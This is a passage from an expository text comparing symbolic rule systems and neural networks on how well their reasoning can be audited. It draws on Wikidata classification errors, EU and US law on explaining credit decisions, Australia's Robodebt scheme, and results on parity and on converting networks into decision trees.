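The builders of a graph must also decide when two names refer to the same thing, as "The Big Apple" and "New York City" do. In a hand-checked sample of 100 cases where Hu and colleagues had merged different names, about 9% were wrong. After a wrong merge, a trace can include true statements about the wrong thing.

### What "is a" means in Wikidata

The link that McDermott complained about in 1976 still causes trouble. Wikidata divides it into "instance of" (Douglas Adams is a human) and "subclass of" (humans are a kind of person). Patel-Schneider and Doğan (2024), in *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes*, point out that Wikidata formally defines neither relation. Editors rely on short descriptions and general agreement.

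The class "human" should contain only individuals, but in June 2024 it included several people whom Wikidata listed as instances of themselves. Patel-Schneider and Doğan also looked at third-level classes, such as "model series", whose members are product lines that themselves contain models. Wikidata's statements placed 3,238 classes at the third level and also placed 3,159 of them at the second, although no class with members can belong to both.

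Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, drew 500 entities from each of six fields, in five rounds of 100. They flagged an entity as inconsistent if its links mixed up the two relations, for instance by making it both an individual and a class. In most fields at least 40% of the entities were inconsistent, and in some, such as genetics and geography, 80% to nearly 100% were.

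These figures are much higher than DBpedia's partly because the test was much stricter. Zhao and Takeda counted surplus links as errors, and they acknowledge that not every deviation does harm. Some clearly could, such as Wikidata's classification of Nishi-Wakamatsu Station in Japan as both a railway station and a human settlement. A person would ignore the second category, but an engine with a rule that every settlement has residents would infer that people live there.

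A single ambiguous name can affect thousands of others. Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024), in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, searched for things that belonged to two classes marked in Wikidata as non-overlapping, such as "abstract entity" and "concrete object". They found about 10 million violations and traced them to 14,480 classes. Of these, 10,656 came under "gene", a name used in Wikidata for both a sequence of bases, which is information, and the physical molecule. A biologist could read "gene" in a trace without noticing that its meaning had changed between steps.

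Doğan and Patel-Schneider could find this mistake with a database query, and they calculated that all 10,656 conflicts would be resolved if "gene" were no longer classed as a kind of abstract entity. Named structure has the advantage of allowing such queries, but they work only where somebody has stated what a name includes or rules out. Andrade and colleagues ran an automatic check on 120,162 DBpedia statements about prominent subjects to see whether each relation connected the kinds of thing it was supposed to. A third of the statements passed and 16% failed. The check could not decide about the other half, usually because nobody had specified what the relation should connect.

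Faulty definitions also caused some of the failures. DBpedia's "academic discipline" was defined to apply only to journals, so the check rejected the statement that Einstein's discipline was physics, although any reader would understand it. The researchers wrote better definitions for a few dozen relations and repeated the check on the 1,243 statements they had read by hand. The share of valid statements accepted by the strictest version of the check rose from 49% to 73%, and about 98% of the statements it accepted were valid.

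## What courts and regulators accept as an explanation

Reliable names make a trace readable, but someone contesting a refusal also needs specific facts from it. An audit of an automated decision has to establish which data the system used, which criteria it applied, whether it followed its own rules, and what would have changed the result. The short trace of the bank's two rules is enough to establish all four. The applicant probably cares most about the last, since they may want to apply again.

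### A refused phone contract in Austria

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know how the company had reached its assessment, and the dispute led to an important ruling on explanation by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22).

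The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The score it sent CK indicated very good credit, yet the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found that CK couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. An Austrian federal court held in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, but the company disclosed nothing more.

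When CK tried to enforce that decision, a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give CK. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to list the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's. These items would suit a table of points better than a neural network. The judgment doesn't describe the software, but the company defended itself on grounds of secrecy rather than complexity.

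The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so that the customer can see which data the company used and contest the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, and a company can't refuse to explain because its process is complex. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different personal data. If the score sent to CK differed from the one behind the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the difference.

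A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied customers access in such cases, but the Court held that the GDPR rules out a blanket exclusion. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the Vienna court still had to decide the dispute.

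The right covers decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement and that significantly affect someone. A lender can't necessarily avoid it by buying scores from another company. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from the Swiss banking law centre CDBF, presents the ruling as a follow-up to the Court's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right.

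### What the ruling means for rules and networks

A symbolic system doesn't satisfy this ruling just by printing its trace. The bank's two steps would probably be enough, but a chain of a hundred rules would be the kind of step-by-step description that the Court rejected. Someone would have to shorten the chain without misrepresenting the reasons. The full trace would be more useful to a court or regulator, which can hire an expert to read it.

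A neural network can meet part of the standard without anyone understanding its weights, because a bank can find out what would have changed the result by running the network again with different data. Here are the answers for the applicant with an income of 40,000, a debt of 18,000 and two missed payments:

| Fact changed, with the others left alone | Two rules do not refuse | Network approves |
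|---|---|---|
| Debt | 16,000 or less | Between 2,500 and about 9,600 |
| Missed payments | One or none | None |
| Income | 45,000 or more | At no income |

The network's risk score changes oddly with income. It falls to 0.51, just above the cut-off, at an income of about 63,000, then climbs to 0.67 at 100,000. Above 63,000, unit A is zero and no longer affects the score, leaving only unit B, which raises the score as income increases.

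Explanations about debt have a similar problem. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that a debt of 9,000 would have been low enough. But if the applicant then paid off the whole debt, the application would be refused again, with a score of 0.51. So an explanation can be accurate about one alternative and still be bad advice.

The extra runs exposed a fault no bank would want to defend, but only because somebody tried those values. A bank can test almost every realistic combination of three inputs, but not of several hundred. It can read the thresholds in a short set of rules directly. A small scoring table has the same advantage, if it predicts well enough.

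CDBF considers this sort of explanation a good method and cites the 2018 article in which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it for automated decisions under the GDPR. However, the Court said only that a national court could find it sufficient. The general duty is still to describe faithfully the procedure actually applied.

### Logs and explanations under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

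Three of the Act's articles bear directly on traceability:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor its operation.
- Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output. The developer must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks.
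- Article 86 gives a person whom a decision significantly and adversely affects the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that made the decision must provide it.

None of these articles requires a readable, step-by-step record of reasoning. A bank could log when its network ran, what data it received and what score it produced without recording why it produced that score. Article 86 comes closest to requiring reasons, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so CK would still rely mainly on the GDPR. CDBF suggests that the ruling in CK's case could also help settle how much Article 86 requires.

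An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It moved the main duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The corresponding date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

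The delay applies only to sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Articles 12 and 13 are in those sections, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. However, the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the delayed part, so a company might argue that no system counts as high-risk for the purposes of Article 86 until December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, from the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns against assuming that every deadline has moved.

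The Act may not apply to some symbolic systems at all. Its preamble excludes software that automatically carries out rules written solely by people, but includes systems that infer from encoded knowledge. The definition probably excludes the bank's two rules but could well include an expert system such as MYCIN. The GDPR's right to an explanation depends instead on how automated the decision is and how it affects the person.

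### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires less explanation but is strict about accuracy. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons in writing. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons, so the lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains how these rules apply to complex algorithms.

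The reasons a lender gives in a refusal notice must be the factors it actually considered. If a standard form doesn't list the real reason, the lender can't just tick the closest one. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the notice must say so, even if the applicant can't see what a car has to do with credit. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so an accurate notice can still leave the applicant puzzled.

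For the bank's two rules, the reasons would be too much debt relative to income and too many missed payments. For the network, the bank must work out which inputs mattered most. The circular warned that methods for explaining a model afterwards only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check those approximations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. It concluded that lenders may not use an algorithm if it is too complex for them to give accurate reasons, and that they can't defend themselves by saying they don't understand their own system.

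The CFPB withdrew this circular in May 2025, along with many other documents. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* lists it, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the CFPB didn't dispute the guidance's content or conclusions in its withdrawal notice.

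The circular interpreted a duty that comes from the Act and Regulation B. As of late 2026, that duty still requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, whatever technology they use. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* criticises the new rule for weakening enforcement and protections against discouraging applicants, among other changes. These changes concern discrimination, not the notice of reasons.

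Applicants also have some rights to learn where a lender's data came from and to correct it. If a consumer report contributed to a refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that the AI used to deny a loan, and offer a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state has also adopted rules on when a company may decline a request for human review (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

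### Robodebt, an explicit rule that was unlawful

Explicit rules can do great harm even when a machine follows them perfectly. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, now called Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly earnings people had reported to the welfare agency. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered and calculated a debt as if the person had earned that average in each one.

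The law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and receives benefits for the next 13 fortnights while correctly reporting no earnings. If the tax record covers the whole year, averaging produces an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight and demands A$5,850, even though the person owes nothing.

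In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

An auditor could have identified the data, stated the rule, confirmed that the system followed it and worked out what would have changed each debt, but the debts would still have been unlawful. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government agencies, reported that the calculations were accurate given the information the agency held. The Ombudsman did not address whether the law allowed the agency to treat an average as evidence of what somebody had earned.

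The explicit rule made that question fairly easy to answer. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, held in March 2017 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. He didn't need the source code or a statistical study of thousands of decisions, because the rule contradicted the law on its face. The same reasoning applied to everyone whose debt rested on averaging alone. If a trained network had produced the debts, lawyers might first have had to establish whether it was averaging incomes.

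But the rule's clarity could help people only if they knew the rule, and the agency's early messages did not make the averaging clear. Many had to look for payslips several years old to disprove a debt. The rule's clarity also did not force officials to act. The royal commission that investigated the scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. An appeal against Carney's decisions would have made the question public, but the agency did not appeal and carried on averaging. The government did not concede in court that a debt based on averaging was invalid until November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

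## What representational power means

People who accept a system that is hard to audit usually expect better performance in return. The common explanation is that neural networks have more representational power than rules. Representational power can mean what a system can express, how compactly it can express it, or whether a learning method can find the right expression. Someone who says that rules can't capture what a cat looks like could mean any of these, and the evidence is different for each.

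### What each approach can express

The best-known result in favour of networks is the universal approximation theorem. Peri, Febbe and Fanelli (2026), in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds*, give the usual version, in which a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes if it has enough hidden units. A function is continuous if its output never jumps. With a single input, each hidden unit of the kind in the bank's network adds one bend to a graph of the output, and a line with enough bends can follow any curve.

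The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. The network may need an enormous number of units, and training may not find the weights. For functions of N yes-or-no inputs, *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) gives a construction that always works but uses 2^N hidden units. With 20 inputs that is 1,048,576 units, one for every possible combination of input values, so the network works as a lookup table.

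Rules can approximate continuous functions in much the same way. A programmer could divide the possible incomes and debts into small boxes, write one rule for each box, and use smaller boxes to get a closer match. Some rule languages can do far more. Prolog's rules can contain variables and refer to themselves, and the language is Turing complete, meaning that with enough time and memory it can carry out any computation a computer can. So neither approach has an advantage in what it can express in principle.

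### Turning a network into a tree

A network can even be turned into a series of explicit tests without changing any of its answers. In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) shows how to do this for networks whose units replace negative sums with zero, as the bank's do. Such units are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs.

For any given input, each ReLU is either on or off. Once one knows which units are on, only multiplication and addition remain, and these collapse into a single weighted sum of the inputs. A decision tree can therefore test whether the first unit is on, then the second, and so on through the layers, until it reaches a leaf that holds the right sum. The bank's network has two hidden units, so its tree has four leaves. Income and debt are again in tens of thousands:

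| Unit A on? | Unit B on? | Output sum |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | −0.37 × income + 1.08 × debt + 0.75 × missed payments − 1.06 |
| Yes | No | −0.55 × income + 1.32 × debt + 0.33 × missed payments − 0.76 |
| No | Yes | 0.18 × income − 0.24 × debt + 0.42 × missed payments − 1.5 |
| No | No | −1.2 |

The bank refuses the loan if the sum is above zero, which corresponds to a risk score above 0.5. The original applicant falls in the first row and gets 0.90, as before. The network treats people with high incomes or no debt strangely because the signs of income and debt are reversed in the third row.

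Aytekin learned something similar from a network trained to compute y = x². The network had four hidden units, so its tree had 16 leaves, but many of the branches were impossible. One required x to be below −1.16 but not below 0.32. Removing such branches left only five leaves, which showed that the network had not learned that the curve is symmetrical.

The difficulty is the tree's size, because each additional unit can double the number of leaves. A first layer of 64 units, which is small by modern standards, gives more than 18 quintillion branches before any pruning. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that an exact tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network, but describes finding and storing all its pieces as a challenge. Aytekin's exact tree is infinitely wide for units with a smooth response instead of a single bend.

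Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, avoid most of this growth by building only the branches that the training data reach. They estimate that their method would take between 3 and 30 minutes on a network with 10,000 hidden units, compared with about 6 × 10^49 years for an earlier exact method. Both figures are extrapolated from much smaller networks. If a new case falls outside the existing branches, the program has to add another. The trees are still hard to read because each test combines many inputs, as the tests for units A and B do. Monke and colleagues therefore summarise the trees by calculating how much each input contributes to the output.

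Converting a tree into a network takes far fewer resources than the reverse. *Multiple Instance Learning with Trainable Decision Tree Ensembles* (2023) describes how to convert a tree into a three-layer network whose first layer computes all the tree's tests at once. The network can be much smaller than the tree if the tree's branches have enough in common. In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) show that M units can represent a tree with 2^M leaves because the branches share weights.

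### Twenty bits in six vocabularies

Parity is a standard example of how much the length can vary. The input is a row of bits, each 0 or 1, and the task is to say whether the number of 1s is odd. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so checking 19 of 20 bits gives a program no more information about the answer than checking none.

To compute the parity of 20 bits, a decision tree that tests one bit at a time must test all 20 on every path, so it needs 2^20 leaves, or 1,048,576. If-then rules do little better. Each rule must mention all 20 bits, so it fits only one input, and half of the inputs are odd. Bannatyne (2015), in *Introduction to Complexity Theory*, uses this argument to show that parity of N bits needs at least 2^(N-1) rules, which is 524,288 for 20 bits.

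A neural network with 20 hidden units can compute whether the number of 1s among 20 bits is odd or even. The first unit switches on if at least one bit is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on up to 20. The weights from these units to the output alternate between +1 and −1. If seven bits are 1, the first seven units switch on, and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, for odd. With eight, it is 0, for even. These are threshold units, which output either 0 or 1, but Peri and colleagues prove that N ReLUs are also enough for N bits. Twenty may not be the minimum, since *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications* (2021) cites a much smaller general lower bound.

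So far this looks like a victory for networks, but a programmer would write sum(bits) % 2, which adds up the bits and takes the remainder after dividing by two. Trees also become small if they can ask better questions:

| Representation | Size for 20 bits |
|---|---|
| Decision tree that tests single bits | 1,048,576 leaves |
| If-then rules about single bits | 524,288 rules |
| The same tree, but with branches that can rejoin | 39 tests |
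| Decision tree that can test how many bits are 1 | 21 leaves |
| Threshold network | 20 hidden units |
| Program with addition and remainders | 1 line |

A binary decision diagram, a tree whose branches can rejoin, is small because after each bit it only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. *Comparison of Random Forests, BDD, and Neural Networks* proves that a neural network of similar size can simulate such a diagram.

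The rules are so long because their vocabulary is single bits and their structure is shallow. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need exponential size for parity if the number of layers is fixed. If the number of layers can grow slowly with the number of bits, small circuits are enough. Even then, a better vocabulary helps. According to the University of Waterloo's *Boolean Formulas*, a parity formula for 16 bits contains 16 occurrences of the bits if it can use a parity gate, and between 64 and 256 if it has only AND and OR.

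The bank's rules depend on vocabulary too. Rule 1 compares debt with 40% of income, which requires multiplication. If the bank's language could only compare a single fact with a fixed number, the programmer would need a series of rules such as "if income is below 31,000 and debt is above 12,400, then the applicant is heavily indebted". Covering incomes from 10,000 to 100,000 in steps of 1,000 would take 90 rules, and the threshold would still be wrong by up to 400. They would also be harder to read, because a loan officer would have to work out that all 90 rules approximate one ratio.

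The parity network is both compact and readable because its units count the 1s in the input. Each unit has an obvious name, such as "at least seven", and anyone who knows the names can predict every output. The example therefore shows the advantage of counting over testing bits one by one, and both networks and programs can count.

No vocabulary can give every function a short description, however. There are 2^1,048,576 yes-or-no functions of 20 bits. By a counting method Bannatyne describes, a circuit of 5,000 gates takes about 133,000 binary digits to write down, so there are at most about 2^133,000 such circuits, and they can compute only a tiny fraction of the functions. The same is true of networks with 5,000 weights of 16 digits each, which take 80,000 digits. Almost all of the functions are patternless, and nobody would want to compute them, so the count does not show whether vision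 or language has a short description. Shane Legg's theorem on the minimum length of powerful predictors, discussed in the next section, is more relevant to that question.

### Patterns over many units

Distributed representations, which represent each thing as a pattern across many units, give networks another way to save space. Twenty units that can each be on or off can distinguish 2^20 things, or over a million, whereas they could represent only 20 if each thing had its own unit.

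*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) compares learning methods by how many regions a model can distinguish, where a region is a set of inputs that the model represents in the same way. A decision tree needs roughly as many parameters as regions, because each region has its own parameters. In a distributed representation, many regions share each parameter, including regions that may be far apart, so the number of regions it can distinguish grows exponentially with the number of units.

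2^n is a maximum. The bank's network has only three inputs, and 20 units connected to three inputs could produce at most 1,351 different patterns. Most of the branches in Aytekin's tree were also impossible because that network had only one input.

A network also cannot attach an unrelated answer to every pattern. An output unit that reads 20 hidden units has 20 weights and a constant, and those 21 numbers must determine its answer for all 1,048,576 patterns. Sharing weights across patterns is therefore useful when similar patterns need similar answers, as when learning about chimpanzees improved a network's guess about gorillas, but it would not help a network store a million unrelated phone numbers.

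Readable units can also provide this capacity. A symbolic system that records 20 named yes-or-no facts about each applicant can distinguish 1,048,576 kinds of applicant. But large networks represent more concepts than they have units, and *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* argues that giving every direction in a network's internal space a single human meaning would lose much of that capacity.

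### Why knowledge graphs use simple languages

In the 1980s, Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman described a trade-off within symbolic AI. The more a logical language can express, the longer it can take to work out what follows from a set of statements.

With plain facts, an engine only has to look up the answer. Simple if-then rules like the bank's are also fast, because the engine can keep adding conclusions until no new ones follow. Suppose the bank knows an applicant has either a mortgage or a car loan, but not which. A plain fact can't record this, and an engine that allows "or" may have to consider both cases. Twenty such statements can produce 1,048,576 combinations. Practical engines avoid checking most of them, but no known method is fast on every problem of this kind.

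First-order logic adds variables and the phrases "for every" and "there is" to propositional logic. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can always decide whether a conclusion follows from premises in this logic. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows, but it may run forever if it doesn't, so a user who is still waiting may not know whether a proof exists.

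People rely on this kind of expressiveness all the time. Lenat and Marcus compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The sentences have the same grammar, but all Swedes have the same king, and they don't all have the same mother. First-order logic expresses this difference through the order of "there is" and "for every". A knowledge graph can list the mothers of particular Swedes, but its triples alone can't state that every Swede has a mother, including those whose mothers aren't recorded.

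Beliefs and wishes are even harder to represent. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Putin wanting the United States to worry that China will blockade Taiwan soon after American tanks reach Ukraine. A knowledge graph that stored "China, blockades, Taiwan" would record the blockade as fact, when it is only the content of a worry that Putin wants the United States to have. An engineer could create extra items for the wish, the worry and the blockade and connect them with more triples, but the engine would then need special rules to avoid treating the blockade as real.

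Most symbolic systems limit what their language can express so that they can answer quickly. As a result, the systems with the most readable facts often cannot express much of what people want to say. Cyc is the main exception, as it keeps an expressive language and uses specialised reasoners.

A neural network of fixed size always finishes after the same number of calculations, even on hard logical questions. It can answer these questions quickly because its answers are not guaranteed to follow from the premises.

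### Whether a learning method can find it

A short representation is useful only if a person or an algorithm can find it. The main practical advantage of neural networks is that their weights can change by tiny amounts, so training can improve them gradually. In the loan example, small changes to two weights lowered the risk score of an applicant who had repaid, which was progress even though the network still refused the loan.

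This kind of training, called gradient descent, relies on such small improvements. For each weight, it calculates a slope, which is how quickly the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation calculates all the slopes together, using only a few times the computation needed to run the network once. Testing each weight separately in a network with a billion weights would require a billion runs for every step.

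Rules give a learning program much less guidance. Suppose it tries to correct the same refusal by raising the 40% threshold in Rule 1. The applicant's debt is 45% of income, so the decision doesn't change until the threshold reaches 45%, and nothing before then indicates that the program is moving in the right direction. Most changes to a rule, such as replacing "missed payments" with "postcode", have no halfway point to try.

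Without a slope to follow, a program has to choose among separate alternatives, whose number grows rapidly as facts and rules are added. With 20 yes-or-no facts, a rule can require each fact to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, which allows 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible sets of conditions. There are about 6 × 10^18 ways to choose two of these sets and about 7 × 10^88 ways to choose ten, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

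Practical rule learners typically build a rule or tree one test at a time, choosing whichever test helps most at that point, instead of trying every combination. This often works well, but it can miss tests that are useful only in combination, and in parity no single bit helps. Methods guaranteed to succeed are slow even when a small tree exists. Lecture notes from the University of Texas (2007) give a running time of n^O(log n) for learning a decision tree of modest size over n facts, and describe the existence of a substantially faster method as a major open problem. If the exponent were exactly the base-2 logarithm of n, 1,000 facts would take about 10^30 steps.

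Gradient descent can also fail, and parity is again an example. Peri and colleagues trained networks with 10 and 16 hidden units on every possible input for up to 17 bits. They proved that 10 units are enough for 10 bits, but training did not find the solution. Training included all the data, so the failure was in the search for weights. Extra units made the search easier, which is one reason trained networks are often larger than the task requires.

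In a harder version of the problem, the learner must discover which bits count towards the parity. *One Network Fits All?* (2021) uses the result that any method that learns only from statistical averages over its examples needs exponentially more examples as the number of bits grows. Two parity rules that differ in even one bit agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess that gets 19 of the 20 relevant bits right therefore scores no better than a coin toss, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

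Ordinary algebra solves this version easily if the examples contain no errors. Each example gives an equation about which bits count, and 20 independent equations identify all of those bits. But whoever sets up the equations must already suspect that the answer is a parity.

Gradient descent is better suited to tasks where an answer can be partly right. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* contrasts judging whether two words are near-synonyms, which is a matter of degree, with checking formal syntax, where any small deviation is an error. Much of language and vision is also a matter of degree. For example, a network that confuses wolves with huskies has already learned a lot about dogs, and further training can build on that.

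People who write rules don't search blindly either. A banker who knows that debt matters relative to income can write Rule 1 without considering billions of alternatives. But this requires already having the right concepts, and nobody has managed to list the ones that distinguish a cat from a fox in a photograph. Another option may be to let gradient descent find a solution and then put it into readable form, as Aytekin did with the network for x². For a large network, that would require a vocabulary in which the solution is short enough to read, and some defenders of neural networks doubt that one exists for vision or language.

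## The argument that rich domains have no readable representation

The doubt that vision or language has a readable representation is much older than today's neural networks. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers have each supplied part of the reasoning, which comes to four premises when put together:

1. Rich domains contain a very large number of regularities that don't reduce to a few principles.
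2. A system must carry most of these regularities to be competent.
3. People can read something only if it is short or divides into small parts that they can name.
4. These regularities don't divide into such parts.

The argument implies that any competent system in a rich domain will be unreadable, whether it is built from rules or weights. If this is right, choosing a symbolic system for language doesn't trade power for traceable reasoning, because a rule base good enough to match a neural network would be just as hard to follow.

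### Skills that people can't put into rules

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote the best-known slogan for this view in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell." A person can pick out a friend's face among thousands but usually can't say how. Polanyi also discussed cyclists, who stay upright by steering into each fall. At a given lean, a rider who goes half as fast must follow a curve with a quarter of the radius. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and memorising it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

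Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, applied a similar idea to expertise. He and his brother Stuart described learner drivers who change gear at a speed their instructor gave them, and experienced drivers who respond to the whole situation without consulting any rule. If experts don't use rules, an expert system built from rules leaves out what makes them experts. The difficulty physicians had in justifying MYCIN's rules to Clancey's team is consistent with this argument.

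But the bicycle also shows a weakness in the argument. Balancing follows a short formula, which physicists found even though riders couldn't state it. So when experts can't say how they do something, they can't tell by introspection whether no readable account exists or whether they just don't have access to it.

Smolensky's hypothesis that intuition works on features finer than everyday concepts is more definite about what experts can't access. Smolensky also has to explain why people write rules at all, and the explanation is cultural. Many people can access knowledge that is stated explicitly, different people can reliably check whether a conclusion follows from it, and novices can apply it with little experience of the subject. Science, a nation's laws and an organisation's procedures all need these properties. On this account, rules exist so that people can share and check knowledge,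 and they needn't resemble what goes on in a skilled person's head. Defenders of symbolic AI want much the same benefits from a trace.

John McCarthy, a founder of symbolic AI, took the hypothesis seriously. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (McCarthy, 1987), a reply to Smolensky, he called a level between symbols and neurons "plausible enough to be worth exploring". He was even more interested in the conjecture that the symbolic level can't stand on its own where intuition matters. Smolensky thought it "far from clear" that connectionist models had enough computational power for high-level tasks. Networks have since proved powerful enough, but their success doesn't show whether their knowledge has a readable form.

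### Seventeen hundred pages of grammar

Engineers arrived at the first premise after trying to write the regularities down. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, contrast physics, where a formula such as f = ma explains a great deal, with the sciences that study human beings. An informal grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages and is still incomplete. They suggest that theories of language may never be as elegant as those of physics. In a post announcing the article, Pereira (2009) concluded that researchers should stop trying to write extremely elegant theories and "instead embrace complexity", using large amounts of data.

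The grammar is good evidence that English doesn't reduce to a few principles. It is weaker evidence that English has no readable description, because people can read the grammar. Reading all of it would take about 57 hours at two minutes a page, and most people who need it look up only one part, such as the section on relative clauses. The problem for defenders of readable systems is that 1,700 pages weren't enough. Nobody knows whether what's missing would fill another ten volumes of the same sort or can't be written in chapters at all.

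Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a stronger claim in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). The essay is best known for describing how general AI methods that exploit growing computing power repeatedly overtook programs built on human knowledge. Its second lesson is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Sutton tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. He argues that these are part of the outside world and endlessly complex, so designers should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity.

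Sutton's history is stronger evidence for this advice about building AI than for the claim about minds. It shows that people did badly when they tried to write the knowledge in by hand. A learning method might still produce something people could read, such as Aytekin's five-leaf tree for x², though that example is tiny. Sutton also mentions that modern vision networks keep a few built-in ideas, including convolution, which applies the same detector across the whole image, and certain kinds of invariance. These are simple, readable facts about space, and building them in proved useful.

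The second premise, that competence requires all this detail, is based on how training reduces a network's error. According to *Interpretability isn't free*, there is no natural limit to the number of useful concepts. Training keeps making finer distinctions because each one reduces error slightly, and these reductions add up over thousands or millions of concepts. A designer who keeps only the thousand most useful concepts therefore loses the combined value of the rest, even though losing any one of them would make little difference.

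But large numbers alone don't make a system unreadable. Suppose a network draws a million distinctions, and a person can read and check each in one minute. A hundred people working eight hours a day would finish in about three weeks. But if any two distinctions can affect each other, there are about 500 billion pairs to check, and the same team working at the same rate would need more than 28,000 years. So readability depends mainly on how far the parts can be understood separately, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

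### Blaming the domain or the network

Some AI alignment researchers use this argument to answer the common complaint that neural networks are giant matrices of numbers that nobody can read. They reply that the difficulty comes from what the matrices describe. A vision network can build up from lines and curves to eyes and faces, but text can be about anything that exists, might exist or couldn't exist. On this view, any system that predicted human text as well as a leading language model would be about as hard to read, even if it contained no matrices.

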